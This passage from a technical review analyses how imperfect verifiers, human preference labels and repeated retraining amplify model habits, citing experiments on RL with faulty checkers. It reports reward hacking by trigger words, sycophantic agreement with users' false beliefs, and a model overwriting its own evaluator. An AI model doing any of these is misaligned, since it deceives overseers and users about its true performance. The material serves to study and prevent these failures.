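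The audit also needs a definition of success. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning. If users want the assistant to consult them, an edit made without asking may count as a failure even if the code works. Under that definition, asking first has merit in itself, and part of what looked like leniency belongs in the merit term.

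### Errors that do not depend on the habit

If T and F are the same for both groups, the gap is (q_H − q_N)(T − F). The difference T − F is Youden's index, J, a standard measure of how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. J is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes. If J is negative, the label passes failures more often than successes, so the loop amplifies harmful habits and removes useful ones.

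*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such errors affect wrong solutions in reinforcement learning. The decomposition covers this case if the "habit" is being wrong, so that q_H is 0 and q_N is 1. The acceptance gap is then F − T, or −J. With a faithful learner, each round would multiply the odds of a wrong solution by F/T. If half of the solutions were wrong, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, one round would reduce that share to 10%.

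Rad and colleagues studied GRPO, which learns more gradually. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, σ. Training makes attempts with a positive score more probable and the rest less probable. On average, correct attempts score J/σ higher than wrong ones.

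In the simplest version of the theory, the model's only parameter is the log odds of a wrong solution. If p is the share of wrong solutions, the average update changes these log odds in proportion to −p(1 − p)·J/σ. Converting a change in log odds into a change in the share brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time. With η as the learning rate, this gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

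Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong solutions die out if J is positive, stay at their old share if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. Among labels with a positive J, more errors mostly reduce the rate of learning without changing its fate, which is the result the title refers to. With J = 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect labels but ends in the same place.

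The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the solution is correct. It describes average behaviour under small updates, with new attempts from the current model at each update. T and F may drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction of change at that moment. The model must also solve the problem sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce.

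To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped test verdicts to produce the chosen T and F, and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| T | F | J | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
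| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The evidence that errors only slow learning is weaker, because the runs with a positive J ended at different levels, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have closed the gaps. The collapse at J = −0.1 looks too severe for a label that is only slightly misleading. Part of it may come from responses that ran past the length limit, because the training software gave these a reward of zero whether or not they were heading towards a correct answer.

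The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more damage than missed successes. The equation predicts this for early training. When 13% of solutions are correct, σ is about 0.19 if the label misses successes and 0.44 if it accepts failures, so the push towards correct solutions is more than twice as strong with missed successes. This may not hold generally. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for a larger grid of error rates, mostly with one run per setting. The best average test reward was 0.896 with 50% missed successes and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. The paper concludes that such differences do not show that one kind of error is generally preferable.

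Other experiments with random errors only partly fit the theory. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although under the theory a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from a reference model. According to Rad and colleagues, the share of wrong solutions then settles below the reference model's share if J is positive, and above it if J is negative. How far below depends on J, so a less accurate label leads to a worse final model, however long training lasts.

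The theory also predicts that if a model has several correct ways to solve a problem, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others, even with perfect labels. GRPO's updates favour outputs that are already common, so a habit that is harmless but has no merit could spread with R at 1 if it belongs to the leading approach. A faithful learner would not show this effect. The experiments did not test the prediction because they measured only accuracy.

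For habits in general, a harmful habit can spread even when J is positive. In the earlier example where asking first lowers the success rate to 40%, the habit appears in only 5% of traces, so it barely affects the overall false-acceptance rate of about 11%. J is high, at about 0.79, but the habit still spreads. The theory excludes this case because it assumes that all wrong solutions are equally likely to pass.

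Real test suites violate that assumption, because a program that exploits a gap in the tests passes every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on ordinary tests with training on much stricter ones, and found that the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps. Other training runs with patterned errors have collapsed. Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent of Rad and colleagues' theory for errors that a model can learn to trigger.

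### Human preference as the label

People may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study models that endorse a false belief the user has stated or implied. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first choose between pairs of responses. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, r. They then train the assistant towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

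In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The factor e^(βr) plays the same part as acceptance does in the loop, and the result has the form of Price's equation:

change in the rate of agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(βr) / mean of e^(βr)

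The covariance and the selection ratio R are both calculated over the starting model's responses to one prompt. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive. R is the mean of e^(βr) among agreeing responses divided by its mean among correcting responses.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × h(1 − h) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses)

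where h is the starting rate of agreement. The direction then depends only on the gap in mean reward. With h at 50%, β at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, agreement rises by about 2.5 percentage points.

Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses score 5 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.5. With β = 0.1, R is 1.04 and agreement grows slightly. With β = 1, R is 0.17 and agreement shrinks, because the rare corrections that score 5 now receive much more weight.

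Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the human comparisons. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the log odds that a person prefers the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If people's choices fit the reward model's assumptions exactly, this average equals the reward gap. If the fit is imperfect, the average guarantees a positive gap only if it exceeds a margin for error.

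Optimisation can reduce agreement even when people choose the agreeing response most of the time. Suppose they choose it 70% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only once in 10,000 times in the remaining tenth, where agreeing is absurd. They choose agreement about 63% of the time overall, but the average log odds are −0.16, so weak optimisation reduces agreement.

Agreeing with a false belief never counts as a success, so q_H is 0 and a_H equals F_H. If every correcting response is right, a_N equals T_N. Training on accepted answers would then amplify agreement only if users accepted the pleasing wrong answer more often than the correct one. In that case, the label would be worse than chance for that prompt, even if it were good on most others.

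People may prefer responses that agree with the prompt because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the prompt's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They did not test this, but in deployment traces the same user usually does both.

The study measured how common the reward gap is on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model was instructed to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

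The different instructions may also have changed the style of the responses, for example by making the agreeing ones more assertive. Part of the gap could therefore reflect higher rewards for confidence or length, which Shapira and colleagues did not control for. On most prompts, the reward favoured correction. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how many prompts the reward favours agreement on, how large the gaps are, and how often the model already agrees.

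The gap predicted the direction of change. The researchers sampled several responses to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the chosen response agreed with the user's error more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on those with a negative gap. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, although this comparison does not isolate the reward gap as the cause.

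Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The penalty is log(R)/β if R is above 1, which brings R down to exactly 1, and zero otherwise. With R = 1.2 and β = 1, the penalty is 0.18. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected model is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. A single penalty for all prompts can achieve the same on average and is more practical than calculating one for each prompt.

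The correction is a theoretical result that the paper does not test in training. To use it, the developer must recognise users' false beliefs and reliably detect when the model agrees with them, even if the model only hints at agreement. If the detector makes errors, training could teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty only stops agreement from increasing, so a model that endorses 40% of users' false beliefs before training would still endorse 40% afterwards.

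## Experiments with checkers whose errors follow a pattern

Real checkers often pass the same kind of wrong solution every time, and a model might learn to produce that kind. The theory of random errors doesn't cover this case, because it gives every wrong solution the same chance of passing. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models learn such errors, with different results. In the first, researchers planted errors in a checker for arithmetic, and habits that got wrong answers past it came to dominate the model's attempts. In the second, the checker was an ordinary set of programming tests with natural gaps, and the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow.

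Both experiments used reinforcement learning with GRPO or a close variant, which scores each attempt against a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

This is a good test of the selection step because it compares only attempts at the same request, so a habit cannot look popular just because it appears on easy tasks. Training favours the habit when a_H exceeds a_N, that is, when R > 1. Unlike a deployment loop, the setup has no users, and rejected attempts count against the behaviour they contain instead of dropping out of the data. The model also makes new attempts after every small update, so 500 training steps are not equivalent to 500 rounds.

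### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models solved roughly one problem in five at the start. Each training step used 64 new problems with four attempts at each, and the main runs lasted 500 steps. The researchers trained the models on the verdicts of a deliberately faulty checker, but they could track the true success rate because they could compute the right answers.

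Some faults made the checker flip a fixed share of its verdicts at random. Others followed a pattern, making the verdict depend on something in the attempt, such as a particular word. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that the models solved on a single attempt.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
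| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and patterned false rejections caused a delay, meaning the model learned more slowly but ended near the level it reached with a perfect checker. This describes Qwen better than OLMo, which lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected a random half of its correct answers.

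Patterned false rejections did little harm to accuracy but changed the models' habits. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Almost all right answers failed at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the checker's language detector. The recognition term was at its maximum here, since T was 0 for answers that the detector classed as English and 1 for all others.

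When the checker's false acceptances followed a pattern, the model's accuracy either plateaued or collapsed. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so rewards no longer differed enough for the model to learn from them, and its accuracy stalled. When the word "python" triggered false acceptances, the model lost even the arithmetic it could do at the start.

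### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

The checker treated "Certainly" and "python" identically, but models trained with the two triggers behaved differently. Those trained with "Certainly" opened their replies with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Those trained with "python" wrote something like a Python program and made up its output. In one example, the made-up output was −33.054, while the right answer was 79.637.

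Every attempt with the trigger word passes, so a_H is 100%. Attempts without the word pass only if they are correct, so a_N equals q_N and R is 1/q_N. If the model solves a fifth of the problems without the word, R is 5. As the model improves, R falls towards 1 but never below it. The odds rule therefore predicts that both words become more common. Once every attempt contains the word, the overall success rate is q_H, which was fairly high for "Certainly" and close to zero for "python".

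Egashira and colleagues propose two predictors of the outcome. The initial trigger frequency is the base rate h, the share of attempts that contain the trigger before training. The conditional advantage measures whether those attempts are better or worse than the rest. To calculate it, the researchers score every attempt with a perfect checker, subtract the average score for the same problem and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the results over the attempts that contain the trigger.

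For a single problem with an overall success rate m and a standard deviation σ, this comes to

conditional advantage = (q_H − m)/σ = (1 − h)(q_H − q_N)/σ

The conditional advantage therefore has the same sign as the habit's merit, q_H − q_N. It does not measure the checker's errors, which were equally lenient for every trigger.

To test the two predictors, the researchers gave OLMo about 60 different three-word triggers, one per training run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

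| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of attempts before training | True success after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

These advantages are modest. If all the problems were equally hard, an advantage of −0.13 would mean that attempts with the phrase succeeded about 5 percentage points less often than average, and an advantage of 0.27 would mean that they succeeded about 10 points more often.

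Of the two phrases with a negative advantage, the more frequent one, "Reason step by", caused a collapse. It comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The other, "Let me verify", had a similar advantage but was half as common. The model stopped using it and learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. Both phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau, even the rare one, because the model learned them together with correct working.

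The odds rule does not predict that "let me verify" would disappear. Attempts with that phrase also always passed, so R was above 1 as long as other attempts sometimes failed. Timing may be part of the explanation. R falls from about 5 to 1.1 as the success rate of other attempts rises from 20% to 90%, and small updates barely change a rare habit in the meantime. But this would only keep the phrase rare, not make it rarer. The decline may have happened because all of the model's behaviour depends on the same parameters, so training towards the style of the successful attempts also removed phrases common in the failed ones.

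Even the "rare" phrases that the researchers tested appeared in at least 5% of attempts, and none appeared in more than 15%, so the results do not show what happens to a harmful habit that starts at 0.1%. The researchers ran each phrase once, and 18 of the runs stopped before the planned 300 steps, mostly because collapsing models wrote very long outputs. Selection cannot amplify a phrase that the model never writes. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker were perfect.

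The checker's initial error rate predicts the result poorly. A checker that passed a random half of all wrong answers did little damage. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it passed only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at first but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. Youden's index has the same weakness when calculated before training. It can start close to 1 if few failed attempts contain the trigger, and it drops to zero once they all do.

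A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. Suppose the checker passes 80% of failed attempts that contain "python", and nearly all attempts containing the word are failures. Then a_H is about 0.8, and R drops below 1 once the model solves more than 80% of problems without the word. In the experiment, Qwen at first headed towards collapse under this checker but began to recover after about step 100. If the checker passes only half of the failed attempts containing the word, the break-even success rate is 50%, and neither model came to exploit the word. Users who overlook failures in only some traces with a habit are closer to these cases than to a checker that passes every failure containing the trigger.

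Using a perfect checker on some training steps removed much of the harm, but the models usually kept the habit. With a perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, because the faulty checker rewarded the trigger and the perfect one did not penalise it.

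### Natural gaps in programming tests

Zhang studied the errors of tests that people actually use. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extended ones. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance.

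The experiment used three small model families, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the questions and thresholds before collecting the data. Findings that answer those questions are labeled "confirmatory", and findings from later analysis are labeled "exploratory".

The main confirmatory result compares two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, one trained with the original tests and one with the extended tests. On 292 exercises that neither had trained on, the copy trained with the extended tests solved 0.20 percentage points more. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the largest loss that Zhang had set in advance as tolerable. During training, however, the copy with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so the weaker tests inflated the reward without measurably reducing performance on new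 exercises.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation between a task's false acceptances before and during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Confirmatory |
| False acceptances as a share of rewarded programs over the run | Flat | Declining | Flat | Exploratory |
| Share of false acceptances with truly wrong code | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% | Exploratory |

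In the Qwen family, false acceptances made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Most came from the 77 exercises whose tests had accepted wrong programs before training. False acceptances made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on these exercises and 2.1% on the rest (a confirmatory finding).

A correct program could fail the extended tests, because some of those tests had errors or used inputs that the exercise did not allow. Zhang audited all 2,821 false acceptances in the Qwen family and found that 47.57% of the programs were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The weak tests did accept wrong programs, but only about half as often as the count of false acceptances suggests.

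Training could have reinforced these mistakes. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false acceptance, so training encouraged only those programs. Yet Zhang found no sign that the models were settling on particular mistakes. On the exercise with the most persistent false acceptances, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another. The untrained models already made the same characteristic errors. Zhang's exploratory interpretation is that the tests selected these existing errors and the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

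By contrast, in one exploratory comparison, the Qwen copy trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than the other copy on unseen exercises with weak tests. In the DeepSeek family, the copy trained on the original tests did 1.39 points better, so the Qwen result is weak evidence of harm.

A model can start writing more wrong programs that pass the tests even if their share of the rewarded programs stays flat. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at an exercise, 40 are right, 10 are wrong but pass, and 50 fail the tests. A faithful learner trained on the 50 rewarded programs would then write 80 right programs and 20 wrong ones per 100 attempts. Wrong programs would still make up 20% of the rewarded ones, but their rate among all attempts would double from 10% to 20%. In a later 800-step run with Llama, Zhang found a slight rise in the rate among all attempts with one statistical method,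 but with another method the rise was not distinguishable from zero.

### Why the results differ

Zhang notes that Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while the gaps in the MBPP tests are natural. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because models also learn to exploit natural errors. The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a judge model that tended to accept stock openings. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

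Planted errors do not always spread. Egashira and colleagues also built a checker that passed any output whose length fell within a certain range. Hitting the range was difficult, so in most settings false acceptances stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. In an experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in judge models. The trained models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

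Model size does not explain the difference either. The smaller arithmetic model had 1.7 billion parameters, about as many as the programming models, and it still collapsed. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main tests with OLMo3-32B and saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse.

The length of training is harder to rule out. The arithmetic models learned to exploit near misses within about 50 steps of a 400-step run, but the slowest of the planted judge biases took 478 steps. Zhang therefore ran a confirmatory test of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama families, with three runs for each set of tests. The share of groups in which only false acceptances earned a reward did not grow in either family. The evidence is strong for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

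*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model on longer tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix reported bugs in real software projects, with hidden tests as the checker. Of the distinct fixes that passed, 26.1% were demonstrably wrong and another 37.3% were uncertain. The researchers then wrote extra tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks. These tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes in a sample.

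When a model was trained without the extra tests, about 19% of its passing fixes on the 143 tasks were ones those tests would have rejected. This share showed no sign of growing during training. Training with the extra tests changed the scores on two sets of unseen tasks by −0.1 and +1.1 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. But the tests used for scoring also accept some wrong fixes, so the scores could not show whether the model made fewer such mistakes. The runs lasted only 80 steps, with about 20 attempts at each task. Zhang and colleagues also cite Arctic-SWE, a project that did report a gain from stronger tests, based on single runs.

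Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes had a clearer effect, raising the two scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. In one such task, the bug report called for a warning but did not specify its wording, while the hidden test required the project's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four failed only because their wording differed. This is a habit-linked label error of the recognition type, and it led training to favour the project's phrasing over equally good alternatives.

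Most plausibly, the results differ because amplification needs a checker error tied to something the model can repeat across tasks. A model can add "Certainly" to any reply long before it can do the arithmetic reliably, so for many training steps adding the word is an easier way to pass than solving the problem. A wrong program that happens to pass one exercise is no easier to write than the right one, and it is useless on the next exercise. This is an inference, because the two experiments also differ in the kind of task, the starting success rate and the number of tasks on which the checker could be fooled.

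Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide some theoretical support. They consider a fixed checker that accepts every right response and some wrong ones, and ask when the wrong ones gain share among the accepted responses. For each kind of response, let s be the change in the model's parameters that most increases its probability, averaged over all tasks. If w is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, it grows exactly when

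(s_wrong − s_right) · (s_right − s_rejected) + w × |s_wrong − s_right|² > 0

The first term is positive if training the model to prefer right responses to rejected ones also makes it prefer wrong accepted responses to right ones. The second term is never negative and increases with w, so training reinforces wrong responses that are already common. In the simplest case, with one task and a separate parameter for each kind of response, the first term is −1 and the second is 2w, so wrong responses gain share only if they already make up more than half of the accepted ones.

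A real model uses the same parameters for all tasks. The effects of wrong responses on those parameters should add up in the average s_wrong if the responses share a shortcut, and largely cancel out if each response contains a different mistake. Cancellation should leave s_wrong close to s_right and both terms small. Moya and colleagues do not compare these two cases, but their language-model experiment shows what happens with a shared shortcut.

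In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits of a sequence according to rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so a response that copied the hint always passed the check despite being wrong. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples copied the hint, so the shortcut was common from the start. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses to correct the training, 95.2% of the responses were correct.

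Coding agents can also find shortcuts that work on many tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false acceptances caused by gaps in the tests from those an agent obtains by exploiting leaked information, such as an official fix it finds on the internet. In another experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

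Asking a question before editing is also a habit that a model can repeat in almost any trace. The arithmetic experiments are therefore a better guide to what happens when a judge or user is lenient towards such a habit, while Zhang's results apply to mistakes specific to one task. Researchers could test this directly by training two groups of models on the same programming exercises. One group would train with the natural gaps in the tests, and the other with a checker that accepted just as many wrong programs, but only those containing a particular comment. If the inference is right, false acceptances should grow only in the second group.

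## What the training step adds to or takes from a habit

The odds rule predicts a habit's rate in the next model only if that model is a faithful learner, and real models are only approximately faithful. Researchers can isolate the effect of training by removing selection, so that each model trains on all of the previous model's output or a random sample of it. R is then 1, and any change in a habit comes from how the model learns, how it generates text, or chance.

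### Calibration

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out what happens when a learner is only roughly faithful. It calls a training procedure consistently calibrated if the new model's average rate of a feature stays within a margin δ of the rate in its training data, whatever that rate is. A faithful learner has a δ of zero.

Their example is a set of photographs of women who, from the picture alone, could be either doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the likelier label will call every woman a nurse, and if its labels enter the next training set, the share of nurses rises. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share steady but is less accurate, getting five labels in nine right instead of six.

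Suppose a share α of each round's new data comes from people and the rest from the latest model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's rate then never differs from the human rate by more than δ/α on average. A short calculation shows where this limit comes from:

1. If the training data exceeds the human rate by E points, the model exceeds it by at most E + δ.
2. Only a share 1 − α of the next data comes from that model, so the next data exceeds the human rate by at most (1 − α)(E + δ).
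3. This equals E when E = (1 − α)δ/α. The model's excess, E + δ, is then δ/α.

With a δ of one percentage point, the limit is 5 points if people supply 20% of the new data and 2 points if they supply half. Without human data there is no limit, and an error of one point per round could add up until the habit appeared everywhere. The proof also assumes that the calibration error does not increase as the data set grows.

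Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three settings. They retrained a model every round on a data set that grew without selection. The model had labelled or written either 80% or half of the new examples.

The first setting was image classification, where half of the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy also improved, because the data set had grown tenfold.

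In the second, a model described who was doing what in a photograph. For activities where about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model's answer was already "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. With a δ of 20 points, even a large share of human labels did little to limit the increase. For activities that mostly showed men, the model's answers shifted towards men.

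The third setting is the closest to a deployed assistant. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences from a collection that included many toxic ones, and the model had written 80% of the new examples. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more likely options, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole.

| After 13 rounds | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
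| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic completions | 14.5%, unchanged | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Under beam search, the habit of producing quotation marks more than doubled at R = 1 and even exceeded the theoretical limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated. When they trained the model for five times as many passes over the data, so that it partly memorised the data, the final figure under beam search was 0.8 instead of 5.7. But this made the model much worse at predicting new text, so it is hardly a practical remedy.

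Calibration error can therefore amplify a habit without any selection, or make it fade. Later experiments on language models have given different results on how often this happens. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites work on GPT-2 by Wang and colleagues in which political bias grew over repeated rounds even when the researchers prevented a general decline in the model's output.

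In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and more traits. They gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism or flattery, trained the next model on its answers, and repeated this. A judge model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a rise of at least 15 points over the first model with the trait as amplification. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, the "bliss" trait, a mystical and effusive tone, stayed roughly constant. In related runs where the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 showed amplification.

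### Sampling temperature

A developer can also make a model unfaithful without changing its training, by adjusting the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely token.

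If a habit depends on a single two-way choice, sampling at temperature τ raises its odds to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.7, a model that learned the habit at 60% shows it in 64% of its traces, and one that learned it at 5% shows it in only 1.5%. Low temperature can therefore amplify a habit at R = 1, but only if the habit is the more common option.

This changes the condition for growth. Let o be the habit's odds among all traces in a round. Selection raises them to R·o in the training data, a faithful learner acquires those odds, and sampling turns them into (R·o)^(1/τ). The result is larger than o only if

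R > ((1 − h)/h)^(1 − τ)

| Base rate (h) | R needed for growth at τ = 0.9 | R needed for growth at τ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.58 | 3.97 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 2.42 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.89 |

With a faithful learner, τ = 1 and R = 1.5, a habit grows from 5% to 75% in ten rounds. At τ = 0.7, the same habit falls to 2.6% after one round, but a habit that starts at 60% grows even if users accept outputs with it slightly less often than outputs without it.

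The h in this formula has to be the rate for one kind of request. Suppose the assistant asks first in 90% of vague requests and never otherwise, and one request in 18 is vague. The overall rate is then 5%. Temperature acts on the 90%, raising it to 96%, which brings the overall rate to 5.3%. Many habits depend on several choices in a row or can begin in several ways, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

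### Chance

Even a learner that reproduces its training traces perfectly can change a habit's rate, because the rate in those traces varies by chance. With n accepted traces and R = 1, the rate h typically moves by about √(h(1 − h)/n) per round. For a habit at 5%, this is 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 traces and 2.2 points with 100. It would be about 1.2 points with the 356 traces in the fifth training set of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld experiment. If many traces come from the same few users or projects, the variation is larger than the formula gives.

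These movements accumulate because nothing returns the rate to its starting value. After 100 rounds with 10,000 traces each, the typical distance from that value is also about 2.2 points. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Upward and downward steps balance on average, but a rate that reaches zero or 100% stays there. If the loop runs long enough, a neutral habit that starts at 5% will reach 100% in about 5% of runs and disappear in the rest. The standard approximation from genetics puts the average time to either outcome at about 40 rounds with 100 traces per round, and nearly 4,000 rounds with 10,000.

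When R is 1, selection preserves a habit on average over many runs, but not necessarily in each run. Rare habits are more likely to disappear. If 1% of traces show a habit, a random set of 100 traces has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and a faithful learner trained on such a set loses the habit permanently.

Chance may explain some of the amplification that Roe and colleagues saw. The "lucky" trait, superstitious optimism, grew when they created it with 24 examples and then trained each new model on 30 or 40 answers. When they started with 26 examples, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth round. With so few examples, a handful of unusual answers can change the next model. Growth also left one "lucky" model producing mostly strings of emojis.

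### The learner's prior

Some changes have a consistent direction because a model learns certain habits more easily than others. The classic analysis comes from research on language evolution. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the previous learner's speech and then produces the examples for the next learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) asked where such a chain ends up if nobody selects among the languages.

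Their learners start with a prior, a probability for each possible language before hearing any speech. They update it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by how well that language explains the speech, and then pick a language at random using the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, as long as the chain can move between all the languages, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to its prior probability. The first speaker's language eventually stops mattering because it enters the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior.

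Suppose two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and each learner hears one example. The prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second, Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give the first language a probability of 36% after one learner, 50% after two and 56% after three. If each learner heard more examples, the probability would still converge to 60%, but more slowly.

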